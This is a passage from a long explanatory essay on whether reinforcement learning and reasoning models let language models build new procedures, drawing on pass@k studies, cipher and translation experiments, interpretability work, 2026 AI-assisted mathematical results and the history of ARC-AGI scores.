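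Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is 5 per cent, but its pass@128 is 99.9 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it might solve 60 of the problems 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 never. Its pass@1 would rise to 48 per cent, but its pass@128 would fall to 60 per cent.

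Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Their mathematics tests used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 per cent ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

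A base model might reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning for the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base model also assigned high probability to chains that the trained model had written, but the researchers tested this on only two problems.

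Distillation, in which developers train a model on chains of thought written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters clearly and consistently beat its base model, however many attempts both had. A network of that size could therefore hold more procedures than reinforcement learning had given it, so the limit in the other experiments came from the training method.

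These results seem to support Chollet, since a model that only gets better at choosing among its existing chains is doing something like program fetching. But they also fit what Patel's friends said about pretraining. If a base model already produces valid solutions to hard problems once in a hundred attempts, then pretraining has supplied most of the reasoning, and making it reliable was the simple addition they described. Patel pointed out in the interview that models go from solving a coding problem once in a thousand attempts to once in a hundred, then once in ten, before they solve it nearly every time.

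### When training goes beyond the base model

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argued that pass@k gives base models too much credit for lucky answers. They counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

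They also explained why rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose half of a model's chains of reasoning are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 20 per cent. The sound chains have an average advantage of about +0.7 and the unsound ones −0.7, so training favours sound reasoning even though nobody checks the reasoning itself. Their criticism of pass@k is weaker for coding, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues had found the same crossover in coding.

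Other researchers asked whether the base models had simply practiced the test problems too much. Nobody knows what a model has seen in ordinary pretraining, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the pretraining data in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue of the earlier paper.) They pretrained small models on invented arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. They counted a solution as right only if every step was right.

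On problems of familiar length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yang Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on longer problems, including those with 15 to 20 operations that the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 per cent. So reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve if the training problems are slightly too hard for it. This is still an extension of familiar material, because the longer problems use the same basic operations.

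A model also has to know how to combine its skills, and the evidence on this conflicts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models acquired new skills during reinforcement learning by composing ones they already had. *Select and Improve* (2026) found this only when earlier supervised training had included some examples of composition. Models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, while models that knew only the separate skills did not improve. In *OMEGA* (2025), which tested mathematical reasoning, reinforcement learning strengthened individual skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

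Part of the difficulty is that a model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong, as in the worked case above, where the advantage was zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by giving models a teacher model's worked solutions to just 20 problems at the edge of their ability, then applying reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5. But the new ideas came from the teacher, so this doesn't show that a model can find them on its own. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, report that with much longer training, models can find strategies on their own that their base models did not reach even with extensive sampling.

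Training an agent might also allow more discovery than training on mathematics, because each action can bring in new information. For example, an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director has to look up the director before it can search for the nationality. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such questions and allowed it 64 attempts at each. Out of 100 questions, the trained model solved five that the base model had never solved and failed one that the base model had solved. Zhai and colleagues call this a real expansion of ability, but six questions are too few to establish that. If training had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur about a fifth of the time.

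More recent studies find the original pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that training corrected a model's answers to 29 school mathematics problems, all of which the base model could already solve within 64 attempts. It also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

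On balance, short training on familiar kinds of problems mostly makes existing reasoning more reliable, while longer training on harder problems can add something new. The evidence for this comes from fairly small models. Companies generally don't release the base versions of their frontier models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on those models.

### Neural networks throughout, or program search?

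Even if reasoning models solve problems that earlier language models could not, people still disagree about whether this refutes Chollet or shows that he was right.

Chollet's own organisation, ARC Prize, changed its explanations within three months. Its *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) described o1 as a move from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning". On this account, OpenAI had still fitted a curve to data, but the data now included many machine-written chains of thought. o1 would therefore do well when a familiar pattern of reasoning applied and struggle when it needed a new one. The post also accepted that writing intermediate steps lets a model combine program components it has learned, whereas a single pass can only reapply memorised programs.

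Chollet went much further in December, after OpenAI's o3 scored far higher on his puzzles. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he wrote that language models had long been unable to recombine what they knew into a new program, and that "the o series of models fixes that". He acknowledged that he was speculating about how o3 worked, but suggested that it searches through possible chains of thought, each of which is a program in ordinary language. The base model would supply the intuition about where to look, and another model would probably judge the candidates. He called this "a form of deep learning-guided program search", the hybrid he had recommended to Patel.

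He also named two ways o3 differed from the hybrid he had in mind. First, its programs were written in ordinary language, which a computer cannot run, so a model had to judge whether they worked, and that judgement may fail on unfamiliar problems. Second, he thought o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled, and could not learn to search by itself as DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned to play board games.

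Neither difference holds for reasoning systems in general. A month later, DeepSeek published results for R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning used no human chains of thought, although this doesn't show how OpenAI trained o3. Refinement loops that write Python run their programs and compare the output with the demonstrations. SOAR, a system that Chollet and colleagues describe, avoids both problems and is very close to what Chollet had proposed. It uses a language model to write and revise programs, then trains that model on records of its own searches, with no human solutions.

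The other interpretation is that these systems are neural networks throughout, so using neural networks was never the obstacle. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes OpenAI's Nat McAleese as calling o1 "just an LLM trained with RL". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought that o1 and o3 might each be a single language model that writes one token after another. ARC Prize's figures fit this suggestion. When o3 had six attempts at each of 100 puzzles, it produced 33.5 million tokens, and with 1,024 attempts it produced 5.7 billion. Both work out at about 56,000 tokens per attempt. The extra computation therefore went into more attempts of the same average length, with no sign that o3 searched more deeply within each one. This doesn't rule out a search inside each attempt, or a separate model that chose the final answer.

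DeepSeek published how R1-Zero works, so there is less doubt about it. The model writes its reasoning token by token, and it learned through gradient descent on rewarded text to check its work and change course. If it solved unfamiliar problems, it would therefore clearly refute the strong reading of Chollet's argument.

The two interpretations are more compatible than they sound, because one describes what the system is made of and the other describes what it does. A network can carry out a search, and the proofs about written steps in the previous section show that its form does not prevent this. Chollet was right that larger pretraining runs were not enough, but Patel's friends had said so too. Chollet also wrote that o3 "proves that architecture is everything". That is true only if "architecture" includes how developers train and use a network, since R1-Zero has the same network design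 as the pretrained model it came from.

Patel's friends were closer to right about how hard it would be to add deliberate reasoning. It was added quickly, and the published version is a simple algorithm that works because of what the model has already learned in pretraining. The three months between the interview and o1 make the work look easier than it was, though, because companies had started before the interview. Chollet noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had hinted at similar research in June 2023.

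### Observations that could decide between them

One useful experiment would be to test later models with and without an outer refinement loop. Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 31 to 54 per cent, so in late 2025 an explicit loop still added something that the model's own reasoning did not provide. If a later model did equally well without a loop, and adding one no longer helped, the network would be doing that work itself. If the loop kept helping with every new kind of problem, that would support Chollet's view that a general system needs explicit program search as its outer structure.

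Another test would compare a model that can run its programs with the same model when it has to work out in text what they would do, with equal computation for both. Chollet's explanation of o3 implies that a model judges its own programs less reliably as problems become less familiar, so the performance gap between the two should widen. A constant gap would suggest that running code is helpful but not essential, and that the network can do the remaining reasoning itself.

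Researchers can also test whether a chain of thought works as a program by changing one step in the middle and checking whether the later steps and the answer change to match. If the answer stays the same, the model is computing it somewhere other than in the text, and it would be wrong to describe its reasoning on that problem as a search through written programs.

Chollet now thinks the main limitation is that models' reasoning depends on how well pretraining has covered a subject, while human reasoning does not. He and his colleagues wrote in January 2026 that reasoning systems had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence" but still had this limitation. Zhang and colleagues found a similar dependence in their small models. When the problems moved to an unfamiliar setting, such as from a zoo to a school, reinforcement learning failed if the new setting made up 0.1 per cent or less of the pretraining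 data. When it made up 1 per cent, the models learned to solve the hardest problems in that setting, even though pretraining had included only the simplest ones.

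## Do models build new procedures or retrieve stored ones?

If models only retrieve stored programs, as Chollet argued, they should do well on common tasks and badly on rare ones, even when the rare ones are just as easy. If they can build new procedures as needed, rarity should matter much less, and most mistakes should come on problems with many steps. Researchers have tested this with ciphers, altered school problems and unfamiliar languages. In 2026, AI systems also solved famous mathematical problems whose answers they could not have stored.

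### Ciphers with common and rare shifts

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of two, "dog" becomes "fqi". Chollet told Patel that language models could handle shifts of three or five, which appear often on the internet, but would fail with an arbitrary number such as nine. He concluded that they had memorised particular cases of the algorithm, because a general solver would work equally well with any shift.

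McCoy, Yao and colleagues had reported a controlled test of this nine months before the interview, in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They told GPT-4 which shift they had used, showed it one example and asked it to decode 100 ordinary sentences for each of the 25 possible shifts. GPT-4 got 82 per cent right for a shift of 1, 76 per cent for a shift of 3, and at least half for a shift of 13, which online forums use to hide spoilers. For every other shift, including 2, it got less than 3 per cent right. The three successful shifts were also the three most common in a large sample of web text, so Chollet was right that models can decode common shifts but not rare ones, though he was wrong to include 5 among those they can decode.

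GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent. It decoded one sentence, encoded with a shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". Accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. On one cipher, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences but 13 per cent of improbable strings of words, although the decoding method is the same for both.

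In these tests GPT-4 had to answer immediately. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) gave it single seven-letter words to decode, with a worked example that decoded one letter at a time. Its average accuracy rose to 32 per cent, and its errors suggested a mixture of methods. Accuracy fell as the shift grew, as we'd expect if each step had some chance of going wrong. But it rose again between shifts of 20 and 25. GPT-4 seemed to have found a shortcut that wasn't in the example, since moving a letter 25 places back gives the same result as moving it one place forward. Accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, which points to memorisation because that shift needs the most steps if a solver can go in either direction.

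When Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 was almost perfect, so it could carry out the general procedure and something about letters interfered. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a similar gap in GPT-4o. When they asked it to write out a table of letter substitutions before answering, its table was almost always correct, but it then got only 10 per cent of messages right for a shift of 6 and 2 per cent for a shift of 9. A model that fails at a shift of 9 may therefore have the general rule, which Chollet inferred it lacked, but apply it unreliably because familiar words bias it towards a wrong answer. *CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark of nine kinds of cipher, also found that models tend to fit decoded fragments into plausible language instead of following the rule to the end.

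Reasoning models reduced the problem. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview decoded ordinary sentences about equally well whether the cipher used a common shift or a rare one, but used far more tokens for the rare one. The accuracy gap between the shifts returned when the answers were less probable. Across answers of all probabilities, the model's accuracy ranged from 47 to 92 per cent.

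*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested 18 models on 625 messages covering all 25 shifts. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o got 79.5 per cent right. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025, got 98.4 per cent at its highest setting, so Chollet's example was out of date within about seven months of the interview. It is less clear whether the task was new to the newer models. OpenAI had used a cipher to show what o1 could do, so its developers clearly had such tasks in mind. To avoid this problem, Chollet's 2019 paper asked for tasks that are new to the developers too.

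### Familiar problems with a change

Researchers have looked for the same pattern in mathematics. Patel's question about the class of 30 students came from the GSM8K set, which Chollet dismissed as a memorisation benchmark. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write roughly 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old one. The leading models showed little or no drop.

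This rules out memorised answers as the main explanation for the leading models' scores, but the models could still be using memorised methods. A new problem about fractions of a class can still fit a stored template, and Chollet never claimed that models stored only answers. A better test changes what the solver has to do.

Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) tried both kinds of change in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did slightly worse on these than on the originals. They then added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly smaller than average. The total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones. Such clauses lowered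 accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 for o1-preview.

Chollet would expect this from a system that matches problems to templates, because "five of them were smaller" resembles the wording of a subtraction problem. But schoolbooks rarely mention a number the solver doesn't need, so some children would probably subtract the five as well, and the experiment didn't test people for comparison. The smaller drop for o1-preview also shows that the weakness varied between language models.

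In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of eleven tasks. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, where the digits go up only to 8 and the second column counts nines, the same sum is 100. Carrying works the same way, but it happens at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 did much worse under most of the changed rules, but usually better than chance. The researchers also checked separately that it understood the new rules. If GPT-4 only looked up answers, it should have failed completely, and if it had a fully general procedure, it should have done about as well as before. People are also slower and less accurate in base 9, though most who understand the rule could get the sums right with enough time.

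Newer models still show some of this effect. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) gave GPT-5 short programs that compare two numbers, with 1,681 combinations of values. One version of the programs followed the usual conventions and the other broke them. GPT-5 used more tokens on the unconventional version but was less accurate, and allowing it still more tokens did not close the gap. The paper attributes this to assumptions from training that interfered with the model's reasoning. The test covers only one kind of program, but it suggests that longer reasoning doesn't always remove the influence of what is familiar.

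### Translating from a grammar book

Patel's best example of a model learning something new was Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no written texts. Google put a grammar book and a dictionary in the prompt of Gemini 1.5, and the model could then translate between Kalamang and English. Patel said it could basically speak the language, "including the complex and organic ways in which languages are structured". He doubted that he himself could learn to build Spanish sentences from a dictionary. Chollet assumed the model was reusing a template from its training data.

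The test came from Machine Translation from One Book, a 2023 paper by other researchers. The book was a linguist's 500-page description of Kalamang, with both explanations of the grammar and more than a thousand example sentences with English translations, so the model could have learned from either.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller version of the model, different parts of the book. They then scored its translations from 0 to 100 by how closely the letters and words matched a reference translation.

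| Material in the prompt | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Grammatical explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and words only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The translated examples made up less than a fifth of the text but accounted for most of the improvement. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book had a 3.6-point advantage over the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues attributed this to the extra Kalamang words it contained. When they presented the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis, the advantage shrank to 0.7. A small translation model they trained on the same sentences translated into Kalamang about as well as Gemini did with the whole book. They found no evidence that the book's explanations helped with translation, although a summary of the language's grammatical features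 helped Gemini recognise ungrammatical sentences.

These results weaken Patel's description more than his argument. The model learned Kalamang words, and something about how to arrange them, from material it had not seen in training, though it did not work out the language's structure from a linguist's account. If the model reused a template, it must have been a general method for translating by analogy with examples, which is itself a way of learning.

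Aycock and colleagues could not control how much Kalamang resembled languages the model had been trained on. To avoid this problem, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) invented pairs of languages for *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*. Each grammar rule has a version for each language, so a rule might put the verb before the object in one language and after it in the other. They gave GPT-5 a complete grammar and a sentence to translate, with no translated examples, and counted only exact translations as correct.

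GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, so it could follow written rules for a language that did not exist during its training. Aycock and colleagues had not seen Gemini do this with a real grammar book. GPT-5 could also put the object first and the subject last, as fewer than 1 per cent of the world's languages do, about as well as it could use English word order. This is difficult to explain as the retrieval of a common pattern. But accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules that a human language would need. It also fell when the target language used a less common script, and it was very poor for Hebrew letters with vowel marks, even though the rules were no more complicated.

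Translation at full scale remains difficult. In *Rashid*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) made unfamiliar languages by scrambling the letters of ten real ones, including French, Turkish and Hindi, which hides the words but keeps the grammar. They gave GPT-5.1 word lists, example translations and notes on grammar. This material helped it translate into English, but only 11.9 per cent of those translations avoided the worst possible score, and only 1 per cent did in the other direction. The scoring was harsh, since one critical error in a paragraph was enough for the worst score, but the researchers also read the translations and found them unusable. A human linguist with the same notes would also struggle to produce a good paragraph quickly, so the result is better evidence of how useful the models are than of whether they learn.

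Training can improve a model's ability to translate an unfamiliar language from reference material in its prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a set of rare languages, with dictionary entries, examples and grammar passages in every prompt. They then tested it on five languages from other families, including Kalamang. The untrained model averaged 0.18 out of 1 on these. Training it to imitate correct translations taught it the training languages, on which this method gave the best results, but lowered its average on the new ones to 0.09. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for good translations, instead raised the average to 0.27, because it taught the model something about using a dictionary and examples that carried over to new languages.

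*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trained a model, PFLM, on no real language, only artificial sequences generated by many kinds of random rule. When PFLM read Wikipedia articles in six languages, its predictions steadily improved as it read more, with no change to its parameters. It also learned to count, including carrying from one digit to the next. After a million bytes, about 200,000 English words, it was still worse than ordinary language models trained on trillions of tokens. Chollet's reply about Gemini cannot apply here, because the training data contained no language from which the model could have taken a template. The model could only have stored a general way of finding structure in a sequence.

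### Steps inside the network

Another way to tell retrieval from construction is to examine the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable copy of parts of the network from units called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced which others on a particular prompt, then changed some of them in the original model to see whether the answer changed as predicted.

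One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have recalled a stored association between Dallas and Austin, or found the state first and then its capital. Features for Texas became active and activated features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore used the state as an intermediate step. But they also found a weaker direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both methods at once.

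For 36 + 59, one group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit from a stored fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the textbook method of carrying the one. The rough estimate fits Chollet's account of addition as interpolation between similar sums. The last-digit features are a lookup table, but the model also used them where nothing in the text looks like an addition problem, such as when working out the year of a journal volume.

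Both cases show a model combining stored parts, which Chollet wrote in his textbook that classic deep learning models could not do when they answer. But the combinations have only two or three parts, and he had allowed for shallow combinations in the interview. Models can fail even at these. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on pairs of invented facts, with the two facts in separate documents. The models could combine the facts if they wrote out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

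Anthropic's method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. It also traces the computation behind only one token at a time. If a reasoning model builds more complex procedures, it would do so over thousands of written tokens, so the method can't show how much of this happens.

### Two open problems in mathematics

A model cannot retrieve the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, but it could still retrieve all the ideas it needs. Whether it built a new procedure therefore depends on how much it had to combine those ideas.

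Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid, scaled so that many pairs are one unit apart. On a grid of whole numbers, for example, the steps (4, 33), (9, 32), (12, 31) and (23, 24) all have the same length, because the squares of the two numbers add up to 1,105 each time. Swapping the two numbers or changing their signs gives 32 such steps in total. If that length is the unit, each point well inside the grid has 32 partners, which makes about 16 pairs per point. Larger grids allow more pairs per point, but the number grows very slowly.

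Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the number of pairs would grow more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every fixed ε greater than zero. Mathematicians mostly agreed with him. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models, which The Decoder describes as a reasoning model, had found an infinite family of arrangements that do better. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, then improved the result to an ε of more than 0.014, as the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) reports. At 0.014, the number of pairs per point doubles each time n grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. This growth is slow, but the number of pairs eventually exceeds that of any grid.

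Sawin was one of nine mathematicians who checked and shortened the proof. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues write that the proof depends crucially on earlier ideas, which they trace, "at least in retrospect", to three groups of researchers. One group is Golod and Shafarevich, whose 1964 theorem lets number theorists build infinite towers of number systems. The new part was combining these existing ideas for a question about points in the plane and making the combination work.

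People had missed this partly because most of the effort had gone into proving Erdős right, according to Scientific American. Even those who looked for a counterexample were unlikely to follow such a long and tedious route through a high-dimensional shape without any sign that it would succeed. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, told the magazine that AI systems "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians". The MAA's account also credits persistence and a willingness to assume that Erdős was wrong, and adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

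The second problem, the Jacobian conjecture, concerns maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). This map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region around each point, is 1 everywhere. Its inverse, which sends (u, v) back to (u − v², v), is also given by polynomials. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero has such an inverse. A constant determinant other than zero guarantees that the map is reversible near each point, but it was not clear whether the map could send two distant points to the same place.

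In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens, in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026), reports that he found the map using Claude Fable 5 and announced it in a casual post on X. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. They verified the counterexample independently with a computer proof system, and others did so on the day of the announcement.

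Finding the map is much harder than checking it, which takes only some derivatives, a determinant and a proof that the map has no inverse. Terence Tao, on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. A polynomial of degree four in three variables has 35 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has 105. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁵⁰ maps to try, so something must have guided the search towards a promising form. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, showed afterwards that some simple properties explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but could not explain the coefficients.

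An exchange with Claude illustrates that the answer was not in the training data. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, shortly after the announcement, whether mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that the premise was wrong because nobody had found a counterexample. A Claude model had helped to find one, but Claude could not recall it in a different conversation because a model with frozen parameters does not retain what it works out.

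People chose both problems, and mathematicians contributed to the Jacobian work. The finished results don't include the failed attempts, so we can't tell from them how efficient the models were. But even if a model needed a million attempts, that would not mean it had retrieved the result.

### A new algorithm, and the meaning of recombination

A third result from 2026 is closer to what Chollet meant by program synthesis, because the model produced an algorithm. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Much faster algorithms existed, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, for some fixed δ above zero, every algorithm would need a running time of at least 2^(δn). Theorists had relied on this to argue that many other problems are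 hard.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that becomes a vanishing fraction of n, the number of variables, as n grows. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's version included a computer-checked proof, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November AI also contributed to a proof of the more famous Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers. The 3-SAT result is more relevant to this dispute because its core is a procedure that most experts thought could not exist and that a model found on its own.

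The objection that these systems only recombined what they had read is largely true for the unit distance problem, but it does not help Chollet's case. Program synthesis, as he defined it, is itself a kind of recombination, and he had doubted that language models could do it at any depth. The unit distance proof applies three lines of work in number theory to a problem in geometry, which is a deep combination by any ordinary standard.

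These results therefore count against the claim that systems built on language models can only retrieve stored programs. They don't show that pretraining alone gave the models the ability to build new ones, since the developers had also trained them to reason. They also don't contradict the cipher and translation studies, because a model can construct a new argument and still be more accurate in areas where it has more training data, just as mathematicians are more accurate in their own fields.

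### Checkable problems and research judgement

All of these successes came in fields where a computer or an expert can tell whether an answer is right. This greatly helps a system that can make many attempts, because it can discard the failures. It also helps with training, since reinforcement learning works best with answers that a program can check. A sceptic can therefore accept the results in mathematics and still doubt that the same ability extends to problems with no clear test of success.

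Choosing which research to do is one such problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two scored near the 50 per cent expected from guessing and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, although all three were among the strongest models in mathematics and programming.

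The test has only 92 pairs. A model that guessed would score between about 45 and 55 per cent two-thirds of the time, so the best result is only about two standard errors above chance. The human score of 77 per cent suggests that the experts' labels are also uncertain. But the scores provide no evidence that progress on checkable problems had carried over to this kind of judgement.

It's less clear that the weakness supports Chollet's explanation. He expected models to fail on unfamiliar tasks, but research proposals and reviews of them are common in pretraining data. The Jacobian counterexample was far less familiar than anything in TASTE. Feedback may explain the difference better than novelty. Checking a proof exposes its errors right away, but a bad research proposal may take years to fail, and even then people can disagree about why.

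## The record on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles

Chollet's main evidence against Patel was that language models could not solve the ARC-AGI puzzles. By November 2026 the best models solved more than 95 per cent of a harder set that ARC Prize had since released, so he can no longer cite that failure. But over the same years developers had increased pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computation used on each puzzle, and only some of the results show which of these raised the scores.

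ARC Prize publishes some of its evaluation puzzles and keeps two other sets hidden. To test a commercial model, it sends the *semi-private* puzzles to the company's servers, at some risk of a leak. Contest entries run offline, and their final scores come from the *private* puzzles, which no company receives. Solvers now get two attempts at each test grid.

### Pretraining alone

By ARC Prize's count, GPT-3 solved none of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o solved 5 per cent in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 14 per cent, the best result that year for a model that answered without a long chain of thought. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, scored about 10 per cent. These results are the closest available test of pretraining alone, although developers had also trained the later models to follow instructions.

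Chollet said in a 2025 talk that pretraining had grown about 50,000-fold since he released the puzzles, while scores had risen from 0 to about 10 per cent, or about two percentage points for each tenfold increase. The slow rise counted against the idea that models of this size had already acquired a general method for solving new problems. It didn't prove that pretraining would never be enough, because benchmark scores can stay low for years and then climb quickly.

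The low scores might have meant that the models lacked the necessary procedures, or only that they had no opportunity to use them. A model that answers directly has to write out a grid of up to 900 cells without first working anything out, so it can't propose a rule, test it and revise it.

### More work on each puzzle

Within a week of the interview, Ryan Greenblatt showed that the second explanation was at least partly right. His system sampled programs from an unmodified GPT-4o and checked them. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists its score on a sample of public puzzles as 50 per cent. On the semi-private puzzles it scored 43 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-4o alone.

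Even if GPT-4o writes a correct program for a puzzle only once in a thousand tries, it will probably write at least one in the 2,048 tries that Greenblatt allowed, and checking the programs against the demonstrations will usually identify it. GPT-4o could therefore already produce many of the solutions, and the main difficulty was finding them.

Jack Cole's team, MindsAI, used a far smaller model and changed its parameters for each puzzle, a method called test-time training. ARC Prize listed the record as 39 per cent on its *Blog* on 21 June 2024 and announced there on 19 July that MindsAI had passed 40 per cent. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent during the 2024 contest, still well short of the 85 per cent target. MindsAI held that record but chose not to publish its code, so the prize went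 to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5 per cent and also used test-time training.

ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard that year for entrants who wanted to use large commercial models. Its rules allowed about 1,000 times as much computation as the main contest, but ARC Prize (2024) was surprised to find that scores on the two leaderboards rose almost together. Jeremy Berman led the second one with 53.6 per cent. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, he describes a system in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs and then improved on the most successful ones. A small model that trained on each puzzle had reached almost the same score, so the large model's extensive pretraining hadn't given it a clear lead.

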